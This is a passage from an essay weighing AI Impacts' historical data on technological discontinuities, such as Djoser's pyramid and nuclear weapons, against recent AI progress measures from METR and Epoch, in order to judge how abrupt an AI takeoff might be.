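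For AI, Sempere raised the 10% to 30%, and put the chance of a jump at perhaps 2% a year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. He said he had not chosen the increase in a principled way. One reason for it was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a discontinuity, but commenters replied that it had continued an existing trend. So two thirds of his 30% estimate comes from his views about AI rather than from the history of technology.

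### What kind of metric height is

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they measure. It classed structure height as a product feature, meaning a metric that describes a usable object but does not come close to capturing the whole purpose of making one. Product features jumped far more often than the other kinds of metric, though the table includes discontinuities that were not robust.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with a large discontinuity |
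| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product feature (structure height, ship size) | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical feature (light intensity) | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance (cotton ginned per person per day) | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other kinds | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The 22 metrics that are not product features average 0.7 discontinuities per trend. Part of the gap may come from measurement, since records of a ship's length are easier to find than records of how well it served its owners.

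Paul Christiano, who helped found AI Impacts and expects a fairly gradual takeoff, explains this pattern, according to Astral Codex Ten, by what people are trying to improve. Progress is smooth on the things they work hard on, because someone usually finds a slightly worse version first. Features that nobody is optimising can change very fast. AI companies will be optimising for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to grow without large jumps.

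Nuclear weapons fit Christiano's view better than one might expect. They were a huge jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of an explosion of a given size. Djoser's pyramid also fits, since hardly anyone was competing to build the tallest structure in 2650 BC and one king's project could far surpass the record. On this view, the pyramid is weak evidence about an industry where many well-funded companies pursue the same improvements.

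It is hard to know whether AI's important abilities are ones that people have been trying to improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of an abrupt takeoff, compares AI with the evolution of humans. Natural selection did not select for science or engineering, yet a modest change from the brains of our ape ancestors produced both. Christiano replies that those abilities jumped because evolution was not selecting for them, whereas AI developers are trying to improve them. Yudkowsky accepts part of this, but doubts that aiming at general ability guarantees a long series of nearly general systems. No one has tested Christiano's explanation directly on the historical data. Grace listed whether trends jump less when more effort goes into improving them as an open question.

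Past AI progress would be a closer comparison, but AI Impacts examined only two AI trends. Neither the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 nor the error rate in the image-recognition contest had a discontinuity of ten years or more. Alexander considers AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, a real jump over earlier Go programs. He calls the exchange of such examples "reference class tennis" and says AI can be compared with so many things that a debater can usually find one that gives the desired answer.

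### Why bridges should bear on algorithms

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more basic objection in a 2021 discussion. He considered the possibility of an undiscovered algorithm that could do scientific reasoning at a human level without enormous computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about computation, and a world with one need not have had more sudden changes in ship sizes or bridge lengths than a world without one. Bensinger therefore could not see how a history of ships and bridges would show whether the algorithm exists.

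Carl Shulman, a researcher on the gradualist side, answered that the history is evidence about how discoveries are distributed. Where thousands or millions of people contribute, their small advances tend to average out, and this has held in computer science too. An algorithm far better than all its predecessors would be an exception. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added that one can expect a regularity to continue without knowing its cause. If new ideas in many fields rarely have large immediate effects, there is probably a reason, and it may apply to AI too.

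Bensinger accepted this form of argument but doubted that it should count for much against what we know about intelligence specifically. He argued that someone in 1800 who learned that a future bomb would use entirely new physics should have estimated its power from the physics rather than from the history of buildings and boats. Shah agreed that new physics would be a good reason to move away from the base rate, but saw nothing comparable in AI.

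I think Shulman's reply works for the collection as a whole but not for Djoser. It depends on many people contributing to progress, and a royal tomb in ancient Egypt is about as far from that condition as any case on the list. A common cause of sudden change in both pyramids and machine learning would have to be very general. Without Djoser, nine of the ten events remain, and the industrial cases among them are closer to AI.

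### A jump at human level

A trend can contain a large jump that doesn't come at the moment that matters. If AI capabilities had jumped in the 1980s and then improved steadily, AI would count towards the 32%, but it would reach human level gradually.

The closest figure for this question is the 14% of total progress that came from large robust discontinuities. Grace reads it as the chance that a given level of progress arrives as part of one. It is ten times the share of data points that were such discontinuities, because one jump passes many levels at once. Djoser's pyramid was a single new record, but it took the height of structures past 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 m. If human-level AI is like one of those heights, it is more likely to fall inside a jump than any one new model is to be a jump.

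Like the 32%, the 14% is probably too high for technology in general. Shah argued for a figure well below Sempere's 24%, perhaps as low as 5%, partly because a jump around human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at any level. He also noted that AI research was already about 60 years old, so people may have already found the easiest large improvements. But AI has many abilities that could matter, such as writing code or predicting politics. A jump in any one of them might cause trouble, and a jump in at least one is more likely than a jump in a particular one.

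A takeoff can also be fast without any discontinuity. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history. AI that helps to develop better AI could produce such growth smoothly, with each step only a little quicker than the last. AI Impacts accepted that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, though people living through it might not notice the difference. A low base rate for jumps is therefore only weak evidence against a fast takeoff of this kind.

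### Years of progress and factors

The rates are hard to apply to AI because AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of progress at the previous rate. Some AI metrics double in months, whereas the height record before Djoser took more than 4,000 years to double.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, the length of task a model completes about half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days from 2023 on. At the faster rate, it grows by Djoser's factor of 4.8 in 296 days.

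The table does the same for other events on the list, using rounded factors from Grace's descriptions. The last column is a new calculation based on METR's recent doubling time.

| Event | Size of the jump | New record ÷ last record | Time for the same factor on METR's trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser | 8,510 years | 4.8 | 10 months |
| *Great Eastern* | about 400 years | about 5 | 10 months |
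| Paris Gun | 227 years | about 25 | 20 months |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 351 years | about 4 | 9 months |
| First nuclear weapons | about 7,000 years | over 2,000 | 4 years |
| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor | 140 years | about 3 | 7 months |

Djoser's jump is ordinary when measured as a factor increase. By that measure it is about the same size as the *Great Eastern*'s, although it is more than twenty times as big when measured in years of progress at the previous rate.

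None of these factors would count as even a moderate discontinuity on METR's trend. To be ten years ahead of the trend, which is the threshold for a moderate discontinuity, a new model would need a time horizon about 250 million times as long as the last one. A large discontinuity would take about 279 doublings, a factor of about 10^84. So a forecaster could be almost certain that time horizons will never have a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, and still think it quite possible that they will grow a hundredfold in a month.

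A base rate for AI would have to measure jumps by something other than a fixed number of years, such as the factor of increase or the number of usual doublings that arrive at once. AI Impacts' data would allow such a count, but the 32% and 14% figures were not calculated that way.

### Jumps and changes of slope in recent AI

Grace noticed that discontinuities often come with a change in the rate of progress. About 15 of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Djoser's pyramid is an example. Grace made this observation quickly and thought someone should check it before relying on it.

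Something similar seems to have happened in AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of ability and checks how well each predicts later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: Epoch's index of general capability, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

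Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the jump is less certain than the acceleration. The three measures also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models for such tasks. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts at each, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

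Single models can look like jumps too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the longest time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, two and a half months later. By AI Impacts' method and METR's recent doubling time, this is about three months ahead of trend. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than 12-fold range, so the true change could be anything from almost no progress to a jump as big as Djoser's. The interval was this wide because METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart.

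The slope of the trend is easier to measure than the time horizons of individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

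*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, had passed in June 2025. The paper suggested that reasoning had temporarily hidden slowing progress in the underlying models. But in November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's view that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

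AI Impacts' method would barely register a change of slope such as a doubled rate of progress, because after a year at twice the old pace, a metric is only one year ahead of its old trend. Yet such a change could lead to a fast and continuous takeoff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the report's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

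Even a perfectly smooth trend in a metric doesn't show when its growth will matter. Perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, has improved steadily. But *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* points out that nobody can tell in advance which perplexity corresponds to which level of skill at chess, let alone to dangerous abilities. Developers have to build the model and test it.
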